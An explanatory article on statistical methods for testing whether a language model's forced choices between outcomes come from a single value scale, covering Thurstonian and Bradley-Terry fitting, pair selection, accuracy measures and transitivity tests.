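# Testing whether a language model's choices come from one value scale

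## What a single value scale is and what else could explain consistent choices

Language models trained to answer questions and carry out tasks reliably pick some outcomes over others. Researchers study these preferences by describing two outcomes in a sentence each, asking the model which it would prefer, and repeating this for thousands of other pairs. When the answers are consistent, a statistical procedure can give each outcome a number so that the model usually chooses the outcome with the higher number. Researchers disagree about what these numbers measure. The numbers may track a quantity that the model computes whenever it reads about an outcome, or they may only summarize answers that the model reached in some other way.

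Suppose a model is given two options, "You receive $5,000" and "A stranger's life is saved", and picks the life. The question is a forced choice, meaning the model has to name one option and cannot answer "neither" or "equal". For the answer to come from a single value scale, the model would have to represent both options internally as quantities of the same kind and pick the option with the larger one. It would also have to use the same quantities in other choices, so that the quantity for $5,000 helps decide whether $5,000 beats a kayak, and the quantity for the life helps decide whether it beats a new national park. A model that only follows the rule "lives come before money" would give the same answer without using any quantities.

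### Preferences, orderings and numbers

In decision theory, a preference is a comparison in which an agent ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that the comparison expresses the agent's own evaluation rather than a judgment of fact. Such comparisons form an ordering if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that an agent who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z. A utility function gives each option a number, with x getting a higher number than y exactly when the agent prefers x to y.

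*Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) states that an agent's preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by a utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive. One such function scores each option by the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so its score cannot be lower. If x is strictly better, its score is higher, because x's score includes x itself and y's does not. Completeness ensures that every pair falls under one of these cases. For example, four options in a strict ranking get the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1.

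Replacing those numbers with any others in the same order, such as 900, 12, 11 and −40, leaves every choice the same. The result also holds regardless of how the choices arose. A program that always picks the option that comes first alphabetically makes complete and transitive choices, so it has a utility function too, even though nobody would say it has values.

Completeness is the more questionable of the two conditions. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Philosophers call options incommensurable when no common unit can measure both, and money and a life are a likely example. A forced choice hides this problem because a model must answer with a letter even if it has no view. But Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model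 preferences* that models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, or say that they are picking at random. An even split over many repeats could therefore mean that the model values the two options equally or that it cannot compare them.

### How far apart, and how often

An ordinal scale records only the order of outcomes, so it does not determine choices that involve gambles. Suppose a model ranks a kayak below $5,000 and $5,000 below $500,000. Whether it should take the $5,000 for certain or a coin flip between the kayak and the $500,000 depends on how far apart the three are in value. A cardinal scale also records these distances. If the model were indifferent between the sure $5,000 and the coin flip, expected utility theory would put $5,000 exactly halfway between the other two. *Expected Utility* (Denti 2015) explains that the numbers on a cardinal scale are fixed up to multiplying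 them all by a positive constant and adding another constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Differences in utility are therefore meaningful, but the scale has no natural zero, so it is meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another.

Choice frequencies are another way to measure distance. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. If only the answers "A" and "B" matter, and their scores are s_A and s_B, the probability of "A" is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s_A − s_B. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give "A" a probability of about 73%. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries, so a single answer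 is weak evidence of a preference. Dean notes that when people's choices change from time to time, we should model the distribution of choices. For this reason, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models, recorded a choice probability for each pair of options, which is the share of repeated answers that favored one of them.

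Whether choice frequencies can measure how far apart two options are in value depends on why the choices vary. *Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011), a review of theories of human choice, lists three possible sources of variation: noise in the utility of each option, noise in the parameters of the chooser's preferences, and occasional random choices. If the noise is in the utilities, the chooser's preference often flips between close options and rarely between distant ones, so a 55% preference indicates a small gap and a 99% preference a large one. If the only source of variation is random choice on a fixed share of trials, it affects distant pairs as often as close ones, and the frequencies carry no information about distance. Any cardinal scale derived from choice frequencies therefore depends on an assumption about noise.

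The formula for the answer token compares scores for the letters "A" and "B" at the end of one particular question, so it doesn't imply that the model scores the options themselves on one scale. The model computes both letter scores after reading both options. The gap between them need not equal the value of the money minus the value of the life, with each value the same in every other question. Among 500 options there are 124,750 pairs, and in principle each pair could have its own gap. A single scale would generate all of these gaps from 500 numbers. This would restrict the model's behavior substantially, so a good fit is informative.

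### One scale or many rules

The shared value scale hypothesis is that the model computes one internal quantity for options of every type and chooses by comparing these quantities. The rival hypothesis is that the model relies on local heuristics, rules that each settle only some kinds of comparison. For example, it might prefer more money to less, a life to a possession, and nearly anything to a disaster. The text that models learn from is full of such judgments, and a collection of them can produce a consistent ordering without scoring the options on a common scale.

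Psychologists debated this question about people first. Vlaev and colleagues group theories of choice by the role value plays in them. In value-first theories, the brain computes a value for each option on its own and chooses the option with the highest value, so someone who prefers a banana to a sandwich will still prefer it when apples and crisps are added. In comparison-only theories, the brain never assigns an option an absolute value. Vlaev and colleagues compare this to a pan balance, which shows which of two items is heavier but not what either weighs. In one such theory, decision by sampling, people compare a sum of money with a few other sums from memory and the situation, count the favorable comparisons, and choose the option whose count first reaches a threshold. In another, the priority heuristic, people compare two gambles by their smallest possible gains. If those are close,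 they compare the probabilities of those gains, and if those are also close, they compare the largest gains.

Many theories fall in between. They keep value scales but let the choice depend on the menu, which is the full set of options. A theory that scores whole options still has something like a shared scale, even if the scores change with the menu. A theory that scores only attributes has trouble with the opening example, because a sum of money and a life saved share few attributes, so something else would have to determine the choice.

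The human evidence in the review tends to suggest that people value an option by comparing it with others. When people chose a value for a 50% chance of winning £200 from a list, the most popular answer was £60 if the list ran from £40 to £70, and £100 if it ran from £90 to £120. No single fixed value fits both answers because, if people choose the amount closest to their value, choosing £60 over £70 implies a value below £65, and choosing £100 over £90 implies one above £95.

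Stable choices, however, do little to rule out comparison as the explanation. Vlaev and colleagues point out that people who always compare against the same background will choose the same way each time, whether or not they compute values. This problem is probably worse for language models. A model's parameters do not change between questions, and these experiments normally ask each question in a fresh conversation, so any background the model compares against stays constant too.

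### Describing choices, computing a scale, scoring value

People discussing model preferences often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a scale describes the model's choices, that the model computes a scale, and that the scale measures value.

The descriptive claim is the most modest, and some researchers claim nothing more. Chawla and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "preferences" they mean only that a model behaves *as if* orderings had produced its behavior, without implying any mechanism. Much of modern economics treats people's preferences the same way. Mazeika and colleagues go further, concluding from good fits and signs of the fitted utilities in the models' internal activity that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

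A scale can predict people's judgments even if they don't use it to make them. By comparing tones in pairs, people can reliably tell apart about 100 levels of loudness. Vlaev and colleagues describe how a researcher can use those comparisons to build a loudness scale that is steadier and more precise than any direct rating and that reliably predicts which of two tones people will call louder. Yet the listeners may only ever have compared tones. Brain recordings leave a similar question open. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does economic value reside in the brain?* (2020), Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv acknowledge that the activity of many neurons covaries with subjective value, but still consider the possibility that the brain does not represent value.

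A model might also compute a value scale when asked, without storing one. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that ratings of gains and losses followed a strongly curved function when models rated each event alone, and a nearly straight line when they could compare events. The study concludes that models construct valuations when a question arrives instead of retrieving them from a fixed function. These valuations would still lie on a single dimension, but a scale fitted to one question format would be a poor guide to answers in another.

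*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a model computes an evaluation. The paper tests for an internal signal that predicts what the model prefers, shifts when the model's evaluation of the same thing shifts, and changes the choice when altered. A signal in the open model Gemma-3-27B met all three criteria. Raising it for one task and lowering it for the other, or the reverse, moved the share of answers favoring a given task from about 1% to about 99%. The options were all tasks for the model to carry out, such as math or coding problems, so the result does not yet show that the model puts money and lives on one scale.

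Even if a model does compute a scale, the fitting procedure cannot show that the scale is one of value, because it works on any consistent set of comparisons. Chawla and colleagues asked models the same kind of paired question about which joke is funnier and which isotope has the longer half-life. Ren and colleagues, whose work *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews, asked models which of two past interactions made them "more happy / less sad", fitted a scale to the answers, and called the result "experienced utility". In each case, the name of the scale comes from the wording of the question.

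Agreement is one of at least two alternatives to value that have some evidence behind them. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked for the main internal dimension along which the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". It was almost identical to the dimension that separated true from false claims about alphabetical order, with a correlation of 0.995. The signal that Gilg and colleagues trained on task choices also separated true statements from false ones. A scale of this kind might therefore measure something closer to agreement than to value.

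The other rival explanation is that the model picks whichever option sounds more pleasant. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, models rated gains more intensely than equivalent losses, the reverse of the pattern in people. So did a model that had only been pretrained. The study's tentative explanation is that people use positive emotion words more often than negative ones, so a model that learns what outcomes are worth from human language would pick up the same bias. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), these representations predict the model's preferences and causally influence them. These findings fit a model that evaluates outcomes using emotion concepts,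 but they also fit one that picks whichever sentence sounds happier. The opening example cannot separate the two because saving a life is good and also sounds good. A choice between a rescue described in the flat prose of an incident report and a small gift described in glowing terms could separate them.

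## Fitting Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry models to a model's choices

If a language model chooses by comparing values on one scale, 500 numbers, one per option, should reproduce its choices on all 124,750 pairs of 500 options. Researchers test this by asking the model about some of the pairs, finding the numbers that best match its answers, and checking whether those numbers predict its answers on other pairs. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) did this on a large scale, and several later studies have used the same procedure with small changes.

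### Collecting the answers

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 one-sentence outcomes of very different kinds, such as "You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". This variety is needed to test whether a model values things as different as money and lives on one scale. Each outcome describes a change from a starting point that the question doesn't specify, so the model has to assume one. A low score can therefore come from the model's beliefs about the world as well as from its preferences. For example, Mazeika and colleagues note that a model that believes cancer has already been cured might give the outcome "cancer has been cured" a low value.

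For each pair, the prompt presents the outcomes as options A and B, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tells the model to respond with only "A" or "B". Some models lean towards one letter or position whatever the options say, which researchers call an order effect. To balance it out, Mazeika and colleagues asked every pair in both orders, collected 10 answers in each order, and used the share of the 20 answers that favored each outcome as its choice probability. If a model picks a kayak in 9 of 10 answers when it is option A and in 7 of 10 when it is option B, its choice probability for the kayak is 80%. A model that always answers "A" gets 50%, the same as a model that answers at random.

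Twenty answers give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 80%, the standard error is about 9 points, so observed shares of 70% and 90% are both common. Mazeika and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that collecting more answers hardly changed the fitted utilities. This makes sense because each outcome appeared in about 36 pairs, so the errors in individual pairs partly cancel.

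Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model draws its answer, mattered even less. It divides the gap d between the scores of the two letters, so at temperature T the probability of "A" is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)). Halving the temperature doubles every gap, which stretches the scale without reordering it. Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and found that the fitted means at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. At a temperature of 0, a model always gives its most likely answer, so repeating a question doesn't show how far apart the options are. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, uses a temperature of 0 to check consistency. When a model answers the same question ten times, at least 95% of its answers should agree on average.

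With fewer options, researchers can present each pair in more ways. Chawla and colleagues used sets of 50 items, which have only 1,225 pairs each, and asked about each pair in both orders and in four wordings. They also replaced the fixed letters with random labels, so that a model's preference for the letter "A" could not favor any item.

### Two formulas for turning scores into choices

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score θ. The probability of choosing A over B is

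P(A over B) = e^(θ_A) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

The Bradley-Terry model uses the same logistic curve that turns the gap between two letter scores into a probability, but it also requires θ_A to stay the same in every pair that includes A.

The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, gives each option a range of values instead of a single one. The value of option A follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. Each time the question comes up, the chooser in effect draws one value for A and one for B and picks the option with the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B². The probability that it is positive is

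P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An option with a large σ is one whose value varies a lot from one answer to the next.

In the Thurstonian model, doubling every μ and σ leaves all the predicted choices the same. Both formulas depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every θ, or to every μ, doesn't change the predictions either. A fitted scale therefore has no natural zero, and a negative score does not mean that the model thinks an outcome is bad. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) fits utilities from −9.65 to +6.62 to the choices of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among 144 classroom scenarios. It concludes that the model strongly rejects the lowest-scoring scenarios, such as portraying Western culture as superior. GPT-5.1 may well reject them, but the fit shows only that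 they lost to nearly everything else in the set, and some scenarios would rank lowest even if all 144 were excellent.

### Two 80% choices and what follows from them

Suppose a language model chooses "A stranger's life is saved" over "You receive $5,000" 80% of the time, and the $5,000 over "You receive a kayak" 80% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in value between two options is the natural log of the odds of choosing one over the other. A rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so each gap is ln 4, or about 1.386. The gap between the life and the kayak is the sum, about 2.773, which corresponds to odds of 16 to 1. The language model should therefore choose the life over the kayak 16 times out of 17, or about 94.1% of the time.

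In a Thurstonian model where every σ equals 1, a choice probability of 80% means that the gap in means divided by √2 is 0.842. Each gap is therefore 0.842 × √2 = 1.190, and the gap between the life and the kayak is twice that, or 2.380. Dividing 2.380 by √2 gives 1.683, so the predicted probability for that pair is Φ(1.683) = 95.4%.

The two predictions are close, but the choice of formula matters more for options that are far apart. The table shows what each model predicts for a choice between the first and last options in a chain where each option beats the next 80% of the time.

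| Steps between the two options | Bradley-Terry | Equal-variance Thurstonian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 99.96% |

When two options are four steps apart, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the language model will pick the lower-valued one about once in 257 answers, and the Thurstonian model predicts about once in 2,600. Under either model, 20 answers would almost always split 20 to 0. The fitted distance between very different options therefore depends on the assumed curve as well as on the language model's answers.

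If the model instead chooses the life over the kayak only 70% of the time, the order is still intact, because the life beats the money, the money beats the kayak, and the life beats the kayak. But the distances no longer add up. Odds of 7 to 3 give a gap of 0.847 between the life and the kayak. That gap should equal the sum of the gap between the life and the money and the gap between the money and the kayak, but it is smaller than either one.

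Letting each option have its own σ does not help. If the value of the $5,000 varies a lot and the other two are steady, the predicted probability for the life over the kayak approaches 100%. If nearly all the variation is in the kayak, it falls to just above 80%. It cannot go lower. Random answers don't explain the 70% either. To allow for models that pick at random when they won't choose, Chawla and colleagues use a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which a share α of the answers are coin flips:

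P(A over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

If one answer in five is a coin flip, the predicted probability of choosing the life over the kayak drops from 94.1% to 88.4%, still well above 70%.

So either the 70% is a sampling accident, or the model compares the life and the kayak differently from the other two pairs. With 20 answers per pair, an accident is possible. The best Bradley-Terry fit to results of 80%, 80% and 70% predicts 68%, 68% and 82%, missing each by about 12 points. If one scale produced the answers, a mismatch that large would occur about 3% of the time. With 200 answers per pair, the same percentages would be very hard to explain by chance. But a set of 500 options contains more than 20 million triples, and at 20 answers per pair many will show a mismatch this large by luck, so formal tests of fit pool the evidence from many triples.

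### Choosing which pairs to ask

Asking about all 124,750 pairs 20 times each would take about 2.5 million questions, so researchers ask about only some of them. Those pairs have to link all the options. If a model compared money only with money and lives only with lives, a researcher could add 10 to the score of every life without changing the prediction for any pair the model compared, and the data would not determine whether a life outranks $5,000.

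Linking 500 options takes at least 499 pairs, but a design with only 499 can't test whether the choices fit one scale. The score gap for each pair could be set independently, so some set of scores would match any answers exactly. Testing this requires additional pairs that close loops. For example, once the model has compared both the life and the kayak with the money, comparing the life with the kayak closes a loop. Loops that include options of different types matter most for testing the shared value scale hypothesis.

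Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, sorted 200 questions into 10 categories of 20 and had models choose which of two questions to answer. They compared question 1 of each category only with question 1 of the other categories, question 2 only with question 2, and so on. This produced 900 pairs in 20 groups with no links between them. Only regularization, a penalty on large scores, fixed the position of one group relative to another. Wang and colleagues note this, and they measure the consistency and strength of preferences only within groups.

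Among the pairs that could link the options, close ones give the most information about distances. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one answer gives about a gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability. This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.01 for a pair that goes one way 99% of the time, so an answer about the even pair gives about 25 times as much information.

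Mazeika and colleagues use this idea to choose which pairs to ask about. With 500 outcomes, they first give each outcome two random partners, ask the model about the resulting 500 pairs, and fit a first set of utilities. In each later round, they take the pairs not yet asked about that are both among the closest 10% by fitted utility and among the 20% whose outcomes have appeared least often. They ask about 500 of these, chosen at random, and refit the utilities. If too few pairs qualify, they loosen the limits and then fill any remaining places with random pairs. The total for N outcomes is 2N log₂ N pairs, which is 8,965 for 500 outcomes, or about 7% of all pairs. They report that this gave higher accuracy than choosing the same number of pairs at random.

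Research on human listening tests suggests that the method of choosing pairs matters. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated listeners comparing up to 32 sounds. Their own method, which pairs sounds with similar scores, recovered the true ranking best, while repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs. When the simulated judgments were very noisy, simple methods that paired sounds with similar scores could beat a more elaborate Bayesian one. Because every simulated sound had a true score, these results show how to find a scale efficiently when one exists.

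Adaptive selection relies on the same assumption. Suppose the current fit ranks the kayak far below the life, but the model's answers about that pair don't match. The procedure will seldom select the pair, because the fit makes the answer look settled. The pairs that would reveal a break between types of option may therefore be missing from the fitting data, and detecting the break would require a separate set of test pairs.

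### Fitting the scores and testing them

Researchers usually fit the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed answers as probable as possible. If the language model chose A over B in k of n answers, the likelihood of that result is proportional to P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k), where P is the probability of choosing A under the Thurstonian or Bradley-Terry formula. An optimizer adds the logarithms of these terms over all the pairs and adjusts the scores until the total stops rising.

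The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict exactly as many wins for each option as it actually had. The procedure therefore produces scores even when no scale could explain the choices. Suppose the life beats the money 80% of the time, the money beats the kayak 80% of the time, and the kayak beats the life 80% of the time. Every option wins as often as it loses, so all three get the same score, and the fit predicts 50% for every pair. So the evidence for a scale is how well the scores predict the choices, not the fact that the procedure produced them.

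An option that wins all its comparisons also has no best finite score, because raising its score always makes the data more probable. Unanimous answers are common. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times for 74% of Autenrieth's pairs. Regularization keeps the scores finite, but the size of the most extreme scores then depends partly on how strong a penalty the researcher chose.

To test the fit, researchers set aside some pairs and see whether the scores predict the winners. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model chose the higher-scored option in most of its answers. Mazeika and colleagues always drew their test pairs at random, even though they chose the fitting pairs adaptively. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* uses five-fold cross-validation, which divides the pairs into five parts and predicts each part using scores fitted to the other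 four.

### What Utility Engineering found

Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure on 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. The open models ranged in size from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Llama 3.1 405B, and the proprietary ones included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok-2. They used the Thurstonian model with a separate mean and variance for each of the 500 outcomes, so the fit had 1,000 parameters for 8,965 pairs. Two of the parameters are redundant, because shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change the predicted choices.

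The fitted scale predicted GPT-4o's choices on held-out pairs with 92.0% accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the same kind of scale to a simulated chooser that answered "A" or "B" at random, and that scale's accuracy was 50.3%. They also measured average confidence, which is the share of answers that went to the favored option in each pair, averaged over pairs. It was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random chooser. The random chooser's average confidence is above 50% only because its 20 answers to a pair rarely split exactly 10 to 10.

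Accuracy rose with capability, and across the models it correlated at 0.756 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Cycles also became rarer, and the largest models produced them less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models' choices increasingly resemble those of an agent with a well-defined utility function.

However, the random chooser is a weak baseline. Beating it shows that GPT-4o's choices have a great deal of structure, since random answers over hundreds of outcomes almost never line up in a consistent order. But someone can doubt the shared value scale without thinking the answers are random, because a model that followed a handful of local heuristics would also beat the random chooser easily. The trend with capability has a similar weakness. It could come partly from small models answering more erratically,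 which lowers accuracy whether a scale or a set of rules produces the answers.

### What the accuracy figure hides

Held-out accuracy measures only whether the predicted and observed choice rates fall on the same side of 50%. If the scale predicts that the model will choose the life over the kayak 94% of the time and the model does so 70% of the time, the pair counts as a success. So does a pair with a prediction of 51% and a result of 99%. High accuracy is good evidence that the options have a consistent order, but little evidence that the distances between them are right. Conclusions that depend on those distances, such as how many kayaks are worth a life, need further support.

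Accuracy also gives easy pairs the same weight as close ones, and most random pairs are easy. In a ranking of 500 outcomes, two outcomes picked at random are 167 places apart on average. Someone who knew only which fifth of a perfectly consistent ranking each outcome belongs to would predict about 90% of random choices correctly. They would get every pair from different fifths right, which is about 80% of pairs, and guess correctly on half of the rest. If the ranking were split into six or seven equal groups instead of five, they would roughly match GPT-4o's 92.0%.

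A few rules could sort outcomes into tiers like these, such as putting disasters below chores, chores below small gifts, and small gifts below benefits to humanity. GPT-4o's answers are noisy, which lowers accuracy, so its scale probably has more detail than six tiers. But the accuracy figure alone isn't enough to tell how much more.

Autenrieth's result shows how much the choice of options can matter. Each set of three scenarios had one that embodied an educational principle, one that was neutral and one that contradicted the principle. If GPT-5.1 simply preferred good scenarios to neutral ones and neutral ones to bad ones, those three tiers would predict about 84% of its choices. The fitted scale predicted 92.79%, only about nine percentage points more. Autenrieth calculated this accuracy on the same 10,296 pairs used for the fit, which probably made little difference because the fit had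 only 288 parameters.

Predictions for close pairs are hard to score. If a model's true probability of choosing A over B is 55%, a sample of 20 answers will have a majority for B about 25% of the time and a tie 16% of the time. Some of the misses in any accuracy figure are therefore due to chance. The rule for scoring ties can also change the result. GPT-5.1 split its ten answers evenly on 1,018 of Autenrieth's pairs, yet the scale mispredicted only 742 pairs in total, so at least 276 ties must have counted as correct predictions.

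With the adaptive procedure, Mazeika and colleagues fitted their scale mostly to close pairs, and they tested it on random ones. Accuracy on pairs that the procedure selected would have been harder to interpret. But the test pairs were easier on average than the fitting pairs, so the 92.0% accuracy mostly describes choices between outcomes that are far apart. It would be more informative to break down accuracy by the size of the predicted gap, especially for close pairs of different types, and to check whether the model chooses an option about 80% of the time when the scale predicts 80%.

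### Newer models and other versions of the procedure

The 23 models in *Utility Engineering* all came out in 2024 or earlier and are now several generations old. Wang and colleagues replicated part of the trend on 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. MMLU no longer separates strong models well, so they used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which these models score between 12 and 57. They also had each model choose between two questions or two work tasks and then start on the one it chose, rather than state a preference between imagined outcomes.

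More capable models had stronger preferences. Wang and colleagues defined strength as the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from 50%, and it correlated with the index at 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for work tasks. Cycles also became rarer as capability rose, although for work tasks this link was not significant without the models that had strong order effects. These results extend the finding that capable models are decisive and consistent. They do not show that one fitted scale predicts the choices of newer models better than those of older ones, because Wang and colleagues did not measure held-out accuracy.

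*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted Thurstonian scales for 28 combinations of model and topic, and every one exceeded 85% held-out accuracy. The paper did not test the trend. It used the accuracy as a check to pass before testing whether the preferences affect behavior.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used a simpler Thurstonian model to test whether further training damages a model's preferences. They gave all 500 items the same variance, which halves the number of parameters, and collected 12,500 adaptive comparisons. They put the options in random order and read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model instead of sampling repeated answers. Reading the probabilities removes sampling noise from each comparison, but option order can still bias the result for a pair shown in only one order.

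Instead of accuracy, Nutter and colleagues reported a measure they call decisiveness. For each of the 124,750 pairs, they took the probability P that the fitted scale predicts and calculated |2P − 1|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a certain choice. The average, multiplied by 100, was 65.3 for Qwen3-14B, 84.8 for Llama-3.3-70B and 67.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A score of 65.3 means that the fitted scale gives the favored option an average probability of about 83%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, is the newest and largest of the three models but did not have the highest score, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

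Decisiveness can fall for two reasons, which have to be distinguished when testing for a shared value scale. Contradictory answers lower it because the fit pulls the scores together, as it did with the cycle of life, money and kayak. Weak preferences also lower it, even when they are perfectly consistent. After Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing an invented reality, its decisiveness dropped from 65.3 to as low as 33.4. They treat this as a loss of coherence, but the model may still have ranked the items consistently and only had weaker preferences. Held-out accuracy would have helped to tell the two apart.

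Another variation adds a term for order effects to the Bradley-Terry model. Wang and colleagues estimated a position bias β, so that the probability of choosing the option shown first is

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_first − θ_second + β))).

They reported β on the Elo scale from chess, where 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. For Llama 3.3 70B, the bias was 483 points on questions and 964 on work tasks. At 964 points, the model would pick the first of two equally good tasks more than 99% of the time.

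Averaging over both orders removes position bias, but it also shrinks the differences between options. Suppose Llama 3.3 70B would choose one question over another 80% of the time if position had no effect. With a bias of 483 points towards the first option, it would choose that question 98% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second. The average is 59%, so a clear preference looks weak. A bias term can recover the 80% if position adds the same amount to every comparison. That assumption would fail if a model relied on position only when it had no clear preference, which is how Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects.

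A bias term can also correct for a question's wording. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Tim used an existing dataset of 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other, such as "legal justice" and "experience sharing". Models answered in their own words, and graders scored how strongly each answer expressed each value. Some questions nudged the model towards one of the values, so Tim included a term for this in the fit. Tim fitted the Bradley-Terry model on 90% of the data, predicted the other 10%, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

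Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4. GPT-4o reached only 63.9%, compared with 92.0% in *Utility Engineering*. The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Tim's had 3,302 values with an average of about 27 contests each, the labels were vague, and the winner depended on graded text instead of a letter. The low figure therefore does not show that GPT-4o lacks a value scale. But the 92.0% applies to one kind of question about one set of outcomes, and a similar procedure can do little better than chance on a different set of choices.

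## Testing transitivity

If a fitted scale predicts 92% of held-out choices, the other 8% could be noise or real contradictions. Researchers can look for contradictions directly, without fitting a scale, by counting cycles. In a cycle, a language model might pick the life over the $5,000, the $5,000 over the kayak, and the kayak over the life. No set of numbers can reproduce those choices, because the life would need a higher number than itself. Economists also worry that an agent with a cycle could be used as a "money pump". A trader could charge the agent a small fee for each swap it prefers, and after three swaps the agent would have its original option back and less money.

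### How to count cycles

Suppose a model compares three options in pairs, once each. Each comparison can go two ways, so there are 8 possible patterns. Six match the six ways of ranking three options. The other two are cycles, one in each direction. A model that chooses at random with equal odds produces all 8 patterns equally often, so 25% of its triples are cycles. A cycle rate of 20% would therefore be a bad result, even though four triples in five are consistent.

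Other ways of scoring have other baselines. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports the share of triples with consistent choices, which would be 75% for random choices. A researcher could also take every case where a model prefers A to B and B to C, and check whether it prefers A to C. Random choices would fail half of these checks, because a consistent triple contains one such case and a cycle contains three. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives a transitivity index for choices between portfolios. Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models score a perfect 1.000, and even the lowest score, 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B, is high compared with any of these baselines.

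The chance of passing also depends on the number of options. K options form K(K−1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(K(K−1)/2) possible patterns of choices, and only K! of them contain no cycle.

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns without a cycle | Chance of passing with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |

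*Aligning with Logic* (2024) measures transitivity over subsets of K items, sampling up to 1,000 subsets, and finds that the score tends to fall as K grows. Part of that fall occurs because larger subsets involve more comparisons, which give a model more chances to make an inconsistent choice.

The same paper illustrates a cycle of four items that a check of triples misses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If the model also compares A with C and A wins, then A, C and D form a cycle. If C wins, then A, B and C do. So checking triples is enough when a model has compared every pair and there are no ties. In *Utility Engineering*, however, the fitting data covered only about 7% of pairs. If those pairs were scattered at random, about 7,700 of the 20.7 million triples would have all three comparisons, and the rest could not be checked.

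### Cycles that come from noise

A model can value options on one scale and still produce cycles, because its answers vary. Suppose it values three options exactly equally, and a researcher asks it about each pair 20 times and records the majority winner. About 14% of such triples will be cycles. The rate would be 25% without ties, but about 18% of pairs split 10 to 10 and have no winner. Collecting more answers makes ties rarer and pushes the rate up towards 25%.

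Cycles produced by chance quickly become rarer as the options move further apart in value. If A beats B and B beats C 55% of the time each, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 59.9% of the time, and about 9% of such triples will show a majority cycle when each pair is asked 20 times. If both rates are 80%, fewer than one triple in a million will. The cycle rate therefore depends heavily on how many close pairs the researcher included, and two models whose choices fit a single scale equally well can have very different rates.

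A null model corrects for this by estimating how many cycles would occur without any real contradictions. The simplest null model is a fair coin. A program simulates 20 coin flips for every pair the researcher asked about and records each winner, then counts the cycles among the triples whose three pairs are all present. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of counts that random answers produce on that set of pairs. Using the same pairs matters because triples overlap. One odd result between two options can create cycles with many other options, so treating each triple as independent would overstate the evidence.

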